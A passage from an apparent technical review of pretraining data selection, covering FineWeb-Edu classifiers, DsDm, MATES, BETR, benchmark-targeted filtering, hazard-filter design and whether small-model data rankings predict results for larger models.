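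Most of the mistakes are borderline. Of the 1,660 pages that the classifier wrongly dropped, 1,473 got a 3 from Llama and a 2 from the classifier. Such losses are acceptable in a quality filter as long as enough text remains. But a hazard filter with the same recall would leave 38% of the hazardous pages in the corpus.

### The threshold

Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold by training proxy models on data filtered at different thresholds, not by the classifier's accuracy. They published the scores as charts rather than a table. A threshold of 3 gave the best average score. According to Hugging Face, higher thresholds improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA. A threshold of 2 also did well and kept 5.4 trillion tokens, so the team released that version too.

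The paper and the web report give different details of this experiment. The paper describes models of 1.71 billion parameters trained on 28 billion tokens, while the web report describes models of 1.82 billion parameters trained on 8 billion tokens from one snapshot. If the web report is right, the team chose the threshold using very short runs, and Hugging Face warns that the snapshot may not represent the whole dataset. The team also trained 192 models, two for each snapshot, and found that some snapshots produced far worse models than others. They looked for changes in the most common websites and for leaked test questions, but found no conclusive explanation.

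They repeated the comparison at a threshold of 3, using 350 billion tokens from all the snapshots. Accuracy rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, but fell slightly on HellaSwag. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best public dataset on that test, needed 300 billion to match that score.

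The average over the benchmarks rose by only about 2%. If the eight tests count equally, the gains on MMLU and ARC alone would raise the average by 1.9 points, so the changes on the other six must have roughly cancelled out. The benefit is concentrated in tests that resemble the grading criteria. The prompt directs the grader to look for material from school curricula, and ARC consists of school science questions. A developer who wants a model that knows school science has good reason to use this filter, but the ARC result is weak evidence that the pages it keeps are better more generally.

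### What the benchmarks did not register

Penedo and colleagues also looked for effects outside their eight benchmarks. Compared with FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages about education and history and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. The team measured the perplexity of models trained on each dataset across many kinds of text. Some of the results were as follows, with lower numbers meaning better prediction:

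| Text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on biology | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| General web pages (C4) | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| Wikipedia articles on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

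The filter roughly doubled perplexity on the first set of tweets and multiplied it by 2.3 on the second, where perplexity was already much higher. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities and Limitations*, a 2025 review, cites earlier work which found that quality classifiers may remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language. None of the eight benchmarks was designed to detect this. The higher perplexity gives a developer reason to test whether the model understands such tweets less well, though it may only reflect less familiarity with their style.

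An educational filter improves a model's grasp of biological text, so a developer who applies one before a hazard filter may start with a model that has more of the knowledge the hazard filter is meant to weaken. Researchers who later tried to filter out medical knowledge worked with FineWeb-Edu text.

### A different judge

Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu beat every other public dataset they tried, but they did not test DCLM-Baseline, which was released at about the same time. Li and colleagues compared the two, using models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 0.28 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline scored higher than FineWeb-Edu on both CORE (48.9 to 41.9) and MMLU (50.8% to 37.3%).

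The MMLU gap depends heavily on the question format, since models trained on the two datasets scored about equally well when Li and colleagues used cloze scoring. Penedo and colleagues very probably used cloze scoring too, because their small model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, whereas the much larger model that Gu and colleagues tracked scored no better than chance on lettered questions until about 400 billion. Penedo and colleagues report 37% for FineWeb-Edu and Li and colleagues report 37.3%, but the two figures probably measure different things. CORE doesn't include MMLU, so MMLU's question format can't explain the seven-point gap on CORE.

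*Quality Classifier Comparison*, an undated set of experiment notes, also shows that the best filter depends on the evaluation, even within a single pool of text. The experimenters filtered FineWeb pages with classifiers trained on different approved examples, kept the top 20% each time and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters. Wikipedia and academic papers did especially well as examples on an internal evaluation. On a measure of how well the models predicted text, examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange came first, with Wikipedia close behind.

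### What the classifiers select

Several later studies examine whether a high score from such a classifier reflects educational value. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, rewording web pages in Wikipedia's style raised the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% of the pages (7% according to the paper's abstract) rose from a score of 2 or lower to at least 3 and so would have entered the dataset. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. The two other classifiers in the study, trained on grades from different language models, reacted more strongly on average.

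Some of these changes may not be mistakes. The FineWeb-Edu prompt gives points for coherence and clear organisation, so a page may deserve a higher grade after a language model has tidied it up. The rewording may also have introduced errors or new material, as the researchers acknowledge.

They also had master's students grade 100 pages by the same criteria. On average, the students graded 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the model that graded pages for FineWeb-Edu. This suggests that some of the problem comes from the original grades, which the classifier learned to copy. But the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewording, so the gap on ordinary pages could well be smaller.

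Nait Saada and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, make a broader criticism. They studied classifiers of DCLM's kind rather than classifiers trained on grades. They propose a definition of quality that doesn't depend on a benchmark. One dataset counts as cleaner than another if

loss on dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty text

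with the same amount of training on each side. This sounds impossible, because practice on the dirty text ought to be the best preparation for predicting it. But training is imperfect, and a model may learn the language faster from clean text. To check that the definition works, the researchers made datasets in which a known share of documents had their tokens in random order. Training on less scrambled data generally did improve prediction of more scrambled data, although training on completely unscrambled text was an exception. When they ranked real web pages by a quality classifier's scores instead, this pattern disappeared.

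They did not apply the definition to FineWeb-Edu, but the perplexities that Penedo and colleagues report allow a rough check. After equal training, the FineWeb-Edu model predicted the general web pages in C4 worse than the FineWeb model did, with a perplexity of 15.6 against 12.7. C4 and FineWeb are different datasets, but both are broad collections of web pages filtered mainly with hand-made rules. By this definition, FineWeb-Edu is probably better described as differing from the general web in subject and style than as a cleaner version of it.

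Such filters can still be useful. Nait Saada and colleagues used one classifier to build an approved set large enough to train on without repeating text, then used that set to train a second classifier. To their surprise, a model trained on the 1% of web pages that the second classifier ranked highest reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the approved set. They attribute this to the second classifier giving higher scores to text unlike the ordinary web, since the part of the approved set least like the ordinary web is closest to the benchmarks. They recommend using quality filters mainly to remove bad data at scale, not to isolate a tiny "golden" subset.

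Concerns about strict filtering predate these classifiers. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Gao, which found that aggressive filtering could lower performance on a wide range of tasks because the filter's criterion was a poor proxy for what those tasks needed.

### Later versions of the method

Developers still use the FineWeb-Edu classifier, sometimes on text that has already passed another quality filter. *IMU-1* (2026) describes applying it to DCLM's data for a small language model, requiring a score above 2.75 in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second. Both cut-offs are stricter than Hugging Face's original, which was effectively 2.5 because Hugging Face rounded scores to whole numbers. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) also describes tightening an educational filter during training, from the top 50% of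 documents to the top 35%, but the developers trained their classifier on human annotations.

The original classifier was trained only on English pages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that this limited its use on Portuguese text, so the researchers trained a new classifier on 110,000 annotated Portuguese documents. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) argues that educational value alone is not enough for efficient pretraining, and describes a classifier that predicts several properties of a text.

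The FineWeb-Edu prompt combines a page's relevance, clarity and suitability for young pupils in one grade, and none of its five criteria covers factual accuracy. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) uses a classifier that scores factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure separately, and its developers keep only pages above the median on all three. They record school level as a label, not a measure of quality, so they don't reject an advanced page for being too hard for a child.

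## Choosing training data to raise a chosen benchmark score

For DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, researchers designed filters, trained proxy models on what each filter kept, and used benchmark scores to choose a filter. A more direct approach, which doesn't require defining a good document, is to pick one or more benchmark tasks, estimate how much each document in the pool would improve a model's performance on them, and keep the documents with the largest estimated benefit.

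### DsDm: estimating the effect of each document

*DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) treats data selection as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the k documents in a pool that give the lowest loss on the target tasks when a model trains on them. Trying every combination is infeasible. Choosing 10 documents from 100 this way would already take about 17 trillion training runs, and the pool in *DsDm* was C4, split into 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens.

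They therefore predict the loss instead of measuring it. A datamodel is a function that takes a list of the documents in a training set and predicts the trained model's loss on one question. Engstrom and colleagues use a linear one:

predicted loss on question q = θ_q,1 × s₁ + θ_q,2 × s₂ + … + θ_q,N × s_N

Here s_i is 1 if document i is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, and the weight θ_q,i is that document's effect on the loss. The basic way to find the weights is to train models on many random subsets of the pool, record each model's loss on the question, and fit the weights by regression. For a task with n questions, each document's score is its average weight:

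score of document i = (θ_1,i + θ_2,i + … + θ_n,i) / n

Because a lower loss is better, the method selects the k documents with the lowest scores. Its name is short for "dataset selection with datamodels".

Suppose the pool has four documents, A to D, there are two target questions, and the budget allows training on two documents. The researchers train four models and get these losses:

| Training set | Loss on question 1 | Loss on question 2 | Average |
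|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| A and C | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.15 |
| B and C | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.05 |
| A and D | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.95 |

On question 1, the weights of A and B must add up to 2.0, those of A and C to 1.9, and those of B and C to 2.3. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives twice A's weight, which is therefore 0.8. The rest follow in the same way:

| Document | Weight for question 1 | Weight for question 2 | Score |
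|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

D and B have the lowest scores, and their predicted average loss as a pair is 1.85. That is lower than the loss of any of the four runs, none of which used this pair. D is selected even though A is better for question 1 and B is better for question 2. Real losses are noisy and don't fit a linear model exactly, so a real datamodel needs many more than four runs.

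With 217 million documents, even training on random subsets would require too many runs. Engstrom and colleagues used an estimator called TRAK, which approximates the weights from gradients. A document's gradient describes how training on it would change a model's parameters. Roughly, a document gets a good weight for a question if that change would also lower the loss on the question. The researchers computed gradients for the whole pool with four models of 125 million parameters, then trained models about ten times larger on the selected documents. This assumes that the estimates carry over to the larger models.

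### Gains on the targets and elsewhere

Engstrom and colleagues first tested the method on four tasks separately. SQuAD contains questions about a passage in the prompt, Jeopardy consists of quiz clues, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage, and CS-Algorithms contains small puzzles such as checking whether brackets match. They selected data with one set of questions and tested on another. On every task, a 125-million-parameter model trained on the selected data did at least as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected data with ten times the compute.

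The DsDm paper compared its method with two others that choose documents whose words resemble the target questions. On SQuAD and CS-Algorithms, neither of these word-matching methods reliably beat random selection. For SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, they chose sober text about the Greek Bible and Soviet government. DsDm chose a dictionary entry for "adventurer" and a rambling advertisement for leather sofas that included a question. Many of the documents DsDm ranked lowest also contained questions and answers, and models trained on those did worse than models trained on random text.

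A second experiment used SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA together as targets and tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on 15 other benchmarks. Averaging the published accuracies by category gives these changes, in percentage points, relative to a model of the same size trained on random data:

| Category (three tests each) | DsDm | Random data, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | +6.0 | +2.2 |
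| World knowledge | +4.6 | +5.7 |
| Symbolic problem solving | +0.4 | −1.9 |
| Commonsense reasoning | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Language understanding | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| All 15 tests | +2.0 | +1.9 |

The bottom row is the basis for the claim that DsDm is worth a doubling of compute. The two models reached the same average in different ways. DsDm's gains are almost all in reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories that resemble SQuAD and Jeopardy. On the other nine tests, accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points, which is small enough to be chance. The lack of a gain in language understanding is surprising, since LAMBADA tests it. When Engstrom and colleagues targeted LAMBADA alone, using 760-million-parameter models, accuracy on world knowledge fell below that of random selection.

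They also tested a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit, and it did no better than random selection. This is consistent with the results in DCLM, where the successful fastText classifier learned from instructions and forum answers. Li and colleagues got lower scores when they used conventional examples like Wikipedia and books instead.

### MATES: influence during training

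DsDm calculates each document's weight once. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, argue that a document's value depends on what the model has already learned, so they measure it repeatedly during training. They take a copy of the current model, train it for one step on a single document, and compare its loss on LAMBADA before and after:

influence = loss before the step − loss after the step

A positive number means the document helped. One measurement takes about 2.5 seconds with a one-billion-parameter model, which is far too long for a whole corpus. Yu and colleagues therefore measure only some documents and train BERT, a small language model, to predict influence from a document's text. They then sample a fifth of the pool, favoring documents with higher predicted influence. They train the main model on this selection for 10,000 steps, then repeat the process.

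The rankings changed a lot during training. Among 80,000 sampled documents, a Wikipedia passage about American football ranked close to the top after 20,000 steps and around 23,000th after 30,000. A one-step measurement is noisy, so some of that fall may be chance. But predictors fitted at a single point in training stayed below a correlation of 0.5 with the measured influence, while the updated ones reached about 0.7.

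MATES chose training data to improve performance on LAMBADA and was evaluated on nine other benchmarks. Compared with random selection, it raised average accuracy on those nine from 44.5% to 45.8% for a model with 410 million parameters, and from 46.4% to 47.5% for one with a billion. The paper lists a standard error of about 1.4 points beside these averages, larger than either gain, but this appears to be the mean of the nine benchmarks' standard errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error is about 0.45 points for the average and about 0.6 for the difference between two models. Each gain is then roughly twice its standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

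Yu and colleagues also ran DsDm with LAMBADA as its only target. It beat random selection by 0.4 and 0.3 points, much smaller gains than Engstrom and colleagues found with three targets.

In a shorter experiment, they replaced LAMBADA with FLAN, a large and varied collection of instructions. The change raised accuracy on ARC-Easy from 42.2% to 45.1% but lowered it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 59.1% to 56.2%. The average over all nine tests was almost the same, at 46.0% and 45.9%.

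### Perplexity correlations: existing models as evidence

Hundreds of public language models already exist, with known benchmark scores. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, use them to choose data without training any models for the purpose. They measured the loss of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 websites. If the models that predict a site's text well also tend to do well on the target benchmark, the site gets a high score. For each site, they sum over all pairs of models k and l:

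site score = Σ sign(error_k − error_l) × (loss rank of k − loss rank of l)

The error is measured on the benchmark, and the loss rank is the model's position when the models are ordered from lowest to highest loss on that site. A pair of models raises the site's score when the model with the higher benchmark error also has the higher loss. Thrush and colleagues take sites in order of score until they have enough tokens, then train a fastText classifier on the selected sites to choose individual pages.

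Even if models with lower loss on a site do better on a benchmark, training on that site may not raise the benchmark score. Strong models predict most text well, so a site can have a positive correlation score even if none of them learned much from it. Thrush and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use public models to measure how the choice of data changes loss, because those models' training data is usually unknown. They prove that training on high-scoring sites is a good strategy if benchmark error depends on a weighted sum of a model's losses on the sites, but only experiments can show whether that assumption is accurate enough.

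The first experiments used 160-million-parameter models and eight benchmarks, four of them translations of LAMBADA. The method's average rank was 1.75, where 1 would mean first place on every benchmark. DCLM's fastText classifier averaged 3.25, but this improved to 1.375 when the researchers also restricted its data to the language of each test, which suggests that much of the method's lead came from finding text in the right language.

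The researchers published their plan before running a second set of experiments, on DCLM's pools. They chose data to raise the average score on 22 benchmarks and judged success by that same average. With the raw pool, the method beat DCLM's classifier, and its advantage grew with model size up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a pool that DCLM's rules had already cleaned, it gave no benefit. This difference could have been predicted from the correlations, which ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 across sites in the raw pool but only from 0.23 to 0.33 in the cleaned one, where the sites differed too little for selection to help much. Publishing the plan in advance makes both results more credible, though neither shows what happened to abilities outside the target.

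### Benchmark-targeted ranking

Apple researchers compared targeted and untargeted scores more thoroughly in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and doesn't estimate the effect of training on them.

The researchers use an embedding model to rank a sample of ten million documents by similarity to each of more than 14,000 benchmark questions. A document's score depends on its best rank for any single question, so a page close to one chemistry question can score higher than a page vaguely similar to all the questions. The researchers then train a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% and apply it to the full pool. They used only the benchmarks' training questions as targets and searched the main pool for text copied from the test questions.

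They made one dataset by targeting ten standard tests, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and another by targeting 39 different ones. They then trained models of seven billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens from each:

| Selection method | Average on the 10 tests | Average on the 39 tests |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, targeting the 10 | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

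Compared with using DCLM's classifier, choosing data to target the ten tests raised scores on those tests by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1 points. Someone who measured only the ten would have reported a clear improvement. The researchers estimate that a model trained on the targeted data needs about 55% as much compute to match one trained on the DCLM classifier's data on the ten tests, but this estimate does not cover the other 39.

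Narrower targets produced larger distortions. In shorter runs, targeting HellaSwag alone gave 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU, while targeting MMLU alone gave 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU. The model trained on HellaSwag-targeted data did little better than guessing on MMLU, perhaps partly because it had not learned the question format.

The researchers also tried targeting text that wasn't from benchmarks. Targeting Wikipedia gave an average of 55.9 on the ten tests, compared with 56.0 for unfiltered data. Targeting a collection of mathematics exercises gave 60.4, slightly better than the 60.2 for DCLM's own examples, although few of the ten tests involve mathematics. This is probably because pages resembling exercises help with tests made of questions, whatever the subject.

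BETR's success complicates Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that textual similarity to a task isn't enough to identify useful documents. Their word-matching methods compared documents with the target text as a whole, and BETR also scored only 58.2, instead of 62.2, when it averaged similarity over all the questions. Similarity seems to work better when one close match is enough for a document to rank highly.

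### The case for a broad target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The Apple researchers apply it to their own results, but they also defend choosing data to raise benchmark scores, arguing that every selection method has a target, even if its designers don't state one. Li and colleagues chose their classifier's examples by benchmark score, and Penedo and colleagues chose their threshold the same way. On this view, a developer who lists 39 benchmarks is more open about what the model is for than one who calls the result "quality".

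The results give this argument some support. The dataset that targeted the 39 tests did as well as DCLM's classifier on the ten tests it had not targeted, although no one had tuned it to improve those scores. Targeting more benchmarks made little difference to scores on the untargeted tests up to about five benchmarks, but beyond that the scores rose steadily.

But the same results show that a broad target mainly makes the choice explicit, which at least lets critics point to what is missing. The lead over DCLM's classifier on the ten untargeted tests was only 0.2 points. Its score of 46.4 on the 39 tests doesn't measure performance on unseen questions, because the researchers used all the available questions from those benchmarks as targets. Both groups of tests also came from the same research community, which favours short questions with answers that a program can check. Success on one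 group is therefore weak evidence about abilities that neither group measures, such as writing a long report.

### Reversing the sign

The same estimates could help to remove a capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as the removal of data that improves undesired capabilities, which is the reverse of selecting data to raise a benchmark score. Chen and colleagues suggest using influence functions for this in future work. An influence function estimates from gradients how a model's loss on chosen questions would change if a document had more or less weight in training. If the questions came from a hazard benchmark, the filter would remove the documents that most reduce the loss.

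A hazard filter also has to preserve harmless abilities, so it would need two estimates for each document. Let h be the amount by which the document lowers the loss on hazard questions, and r the amount by which it lowers the loss on retain questions. One natural rule is to remove the documents with the highest values of

h − λ × r

where λ sets how much the designers care about harmless abilities. With λ at zero, the filter might remove a good biology textbook because it helps with both kinds of question.

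This approach could find useful documents that don't look dangerous, just as DsDm found the sofa advertisement. It also wouldn't depend on a list of a benchmark's source papers. That matters because *SHRED* (2026) reports that many WMDP questions rely on knowledge from outside the papers released with the test. The approach also works with loss, which can show a document's effect even when a small proxy still answers no better than chance.

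The most similar experiments concern offensive or unsafe responses rather than weapons knowledge. *IF-Guide* (2025), which appeared two months before the post by Chen and colleagues, uses influence to find the training tokens responsible for toxic output. Its researchers found that applying existing influence functions directly did not trace toxicity well, so they designed a new score. They also changed the training objective to stop the model from learning those tokens, and they report less toxicity than with existing filters.

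*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, tested one such method, LESS, by removing the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe and retraining the model. In one setting, this improved safety more than removing 30 examples chosen by a safety classifier. A pretraining corpus is far larger than 30 examples, and LESS requires a lot of compute. When Yu and colleagues used it to select data for their 410-million-parameter model, it needed 39 times the compute of random selection and improved average accuracy by 0.1 points.

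No published study seems to have removed pretraining documents according to their influence on a hazard benchmark and then trained a new model, though a brief search could have missed one. Repeated information would be a problem for this method, because a linear datamodel gives each document a fixed effect, whatever else is in the training set. If ten pages state the same dangerous fact and a model needs only one of them to learn it, a given page makes a difference only when the other nine are absent, which happens in about 1 in 512 random halves of the corpus. All ten pages therefore get weights close to zero, and the filter keeps them. The same error is mostly harmless in a quality filter, since a model that has one of the pages doesn't need the rest.

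The result would also be hard to judge. A lower WMDP score would show that the optimisation worked, but the filter might have removed only pages of biology questions and answers while keeping the same facts in prose. Setting aside some of the questions for testing would not be enough. The Apple researchers scored 62.3 when they targeted a benchmark's training questions and 62.4 when they targeted its test questions, because the two sets are so alike. A convincing test would need hazard questions written by different people, based on different sources and in a different format.

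## Whether small-model rankings hold for large models

Most of the filter comparisons described so far are useful to a developer only if the dataset that gives the best small model also gives the best large one. DCLM found some evidence for this, with strong correlations between small-model and larger-model results across ten datasets. Three studies from 2025 test it more directly by training small and larger models on the same collections of datasets. To keep this affordable, the researchers limited the larger models to between 760 million and about 1.2 billion parameters. Their results are therefore more informative about the step from tiny models to small ones than about the much larger models that companies release.

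### DataDecide's 300 pairs

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes and three random seeds. A seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the documents. The models ranged from 4 million to about a billion parameters, and the full runs used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio in DCLM's "1x" scales. The project took about 820,000 H100 hours, roughly ten times as many as FineWeb's experiments took.

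The datasets included C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma, a public mixture of web pages, papers, code and other sources. The rest were variations on these that left out Dolma's code or Reddit posts, mixed Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, or applied quality filters with different thresholds.

With 25 datasets there are 300 possible pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues identified the winner at the largest size by averaging three runs on ten multiple-choice tests with cloze scoring. They then checked whether a smaller model would have picked the same winner:

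decision accuracy = pairs with the same winner at both sizes / all pairs

Models with 150 million parameters picked the right dataset in about 80% of pairs, or about 240 of 300, compared with 50% for guessing. By the usual estimate, training each of these models took about 2% of the compute needed for a one-billion-parameter model.

Decision accuracy counts every mistake equally, whether the two datasets' scores are nearly equal or very different. The winner at the largest size depends partly on chance. On most of the tests, the standard deviation between runs was as high as two percentage points for some datasets. Averaging three such runs gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, or 1.6 for the difference between two such datasets. No small model could reliably predict the winner when the two scores differ by much less than that.

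The tests also differed greatly in how much compute small models needed to predict the winner. On ARC-Easy, they needed about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. On HellaSwag they needed far more, and on BoolQ their predictions were no better than trivial until the experimenters used partly trained copies of the target models. A claim that small models are right 80% of the time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it refers to.

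### Probabilities as an early signal

Accuracy discards a lot of information. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 after training on one dataset and 0.05 after training on another, but gives some wrong answer 0.10 both times. Its accuracy on the question is zero in both cases, even though the second dataset brought it closer to the right answer.

Magnusson and colleagues therefore tried ranking the small models by probability and the large ones by accuracy. Two measures worked best at most small sizes: the average probability of the correct answer, and the total probability of all the answers offered, right and wrong, corrected for length. With measures of this kind, the small models' rankings matched the large models' on more than 80% of pairs for MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests. This took 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly enough to train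 the ten-million-parameter model in the collection.

Magnusson and colleagues suggest that including the probability of wrong answers helps because those answers usually come from the test's subject area, so a high total shows that the model was trained on text from that area. This makes the total useful for choosing a quality filter. It is ambiguous for a hazard filter because a low total, like a high loss, could mean that the model lacks the facts or that the vocabulary is unfamiliar. Accuracy was a better predictor than both probability measures once the small models used more than a tenth of the target's compute.

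Researchers can also train small models of several sizes on each dataset, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the target size. In principle, this could predict when one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at a single size can't do. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none gave better decisions than ranking at a single size for the same compute. The standard version's predictions of the large models' accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average.

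### Losses across a 175-fold gap in compute

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) asked whether changing the training data affects small and large models in the same way. They trained models on ten datasets. Six came from particular sources, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, or from a broad mixture. The other four were selections from C4, including the documents that DsDm rated best and those it rated worst. They measured every model's loss on six collections of test text, then plotted the small models' losses against those of a 760-million-parameter model trained on the same data.

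The losses generally lay close to a straight line, even for models of 57 million parameters trained with 175 times less compute than the large models. The small models used less compute because they had about 13 times fewer parameters and were trained on fewer tokens.

At a 370-fold gap, with models of about 40 million parameters, agreement weakened on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Khaddaj and colleagues describe these smallest models as poor predictors, but agreement remained high on the other four collections, and the paper's appendix still calls the overall correlation very strong. These results suggest that agreement declines gradually and by different amounts on different tests, with no clear cut-off between 175-fold and 370-fold gaps. The appendix also gives different figures for the small model in the main comparison, listing 82 million parameters and an 85-fold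 gap.

On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, small models' accuracy was no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked the large model's. Like DataDecide's results with probabilities, this suggests that a small model can be a useful proxy even when its accuracy is at chance.

However, the ten datasets differed greatly. A model trained only on scientific papers will predict stories badly at any size, and such extremes can inflate a correlation, as they could have in DCLM. Developers more often choose between two filtered versions of the same crawl, which differ much less. Selecting individual documents also seems to need a closer match in scale. When the researchers used proxies to choose documents with DsDm, the benefit to the 760-million-parameter model began to decline once the proxy used about a quarter of that model's compute, although the proxy's choices still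 beat random selection.

### A shared learning rate can pick the wrong dataset

DataDecide and DCLM both use the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that datasets should instead be compared by the lowest loss each gives with its own best settings. Their reason is that in a company, one team chooses the data and another then tunes the training settings for it.

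To test this, they prepared 23 datasets, including mixtures of sources, established web corpora, and versions with different quality filters or rules against repetition. Their proxies had 70 million or 125 million parameters, and their targets had 774 million or 1 billion. For each dataset, they tuned the target over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay. This made 72 combinations per dataset, or 1,656 across all the datasets for one target model. Including the proxies, they completed more than 20,000 runs.

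The study measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With standard learning rates for the proxies, the correlation with the tuned targets was below 0.75. If losses follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.75 means choosing correctly in about 78% of pairs. This is close to DataDecide's 80%, although the two studies describe their findings very differently.

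Wang and colleagues also measured how much these mistakes could raise a large model's final loss. A data team might pass only its top few candidate datasets to the training team, which then tunes a large model on each. If the best dataset isn't among them, tuning won't recover it. With standard proxy settings and few candidates passed on, the final loss could be more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset, which means a perplexity at least 28% higher.

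One reversal involved DCLM-Baseline and a version with stricter limits on documents that repeat phrases of five to ten words. With 125-million-parameter models, DCLM-Baseline gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate. Wang and colleagues think DCLM-Baseline's greater tolerance of repetition suits smaller learning rates. Li and colleagues had compared three datasets and found the same ranking at all their settings, but those datasets were much further apart in quality.

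### An invented example of a reversal

For a single training step, Wang and colleagues approximate the effect of the learning rate η as

change in test loss ≈ −η × a + (η² / 2) × b

The number a measures how closely the step's direction matches the direction that would reduce the test loss. The number b measures the curvature of the loss along the step, which determines how quickly a longer step overshoots. Both depend on the dataset.

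Suppose dataset A has a = 4 and b = 40, and dataset B has a = 3 and b = 25. A step on A points in a better direction, but it also overshoots sooner. The formula gives these reductions in test loss:

| Learning rate | Dataset A | Dataset B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.029 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.175 | A |
| 0.12 | 0.192 | 0.180 | A |
| 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.160 | B |

Dataset A does best at a rate of 0.10 and dataset B at 0.12. At those rates, A scores higher, with 0.200 to B's 0.180. A researcher who used 0.16 for both would choose B, but only because that rate is especially bad for A.

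At very small learning rates the squared term almost disappears, so the order depends on *a* alone. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training proxies at rates of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, well below the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴ for such models. Below 10⁻⁴, the rank correlation with the tuned targets rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy. By the same rough conversion as before, a correlation of 0.92 means that proxy and target put about 88% of pairs in the same order. The results also varied less between seeds.

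The one-step formula explains why small rates give a stable order, but it doesn't guarantee that the order is right. The largest reduction a dataset can achieve is a² / (2b), which also depends on the curvature, b. If B had b = 10, its best reduction would be 0.45, far more than A's 0.20, yet the smallest rate would still rank A higher. The case for tiny rates therefore rests on the experiments and a proof for a much simpler kind of model. In the experiments, running totals of a from the 125-million and 774-million-parameter models had a correlation above 0.98 when the rate was small.

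Training with a tiny learning rate has a drawback for judging filters because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it mainly measures how similar the training text is to the test text. Ten of their 23 datasets came from the Pile, a collection of 22 sources, and their main yardstick was loss on held-out text from the Pile, which may have favoured a measure of similarity. Agreement also improved on five separate benchmarks, so this overlap can't fully explain the result. But a model trained this way learns very slowly. For a hazard filter, it could show that the remaining text is less similar to the hazard test without showing whether a properly trained model would lack the knowledge.

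### Four causes of reversal

When different datasets work best for the small and large models, the cause may be chance, poorly chosen settings, repeated data or a real effect of model size, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Chance is the easiest to check. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, changing only the starting parameters in ten and only the order of the data in the other ten. Scores also varied within a run, with accuracy on the harder part of ARC spanning 1.7 points over the last 30 saved copies of one model. Across benchmarks, this variation correlated closely with the differences between the models, so a team can estimate the noise from copies it has already saved.

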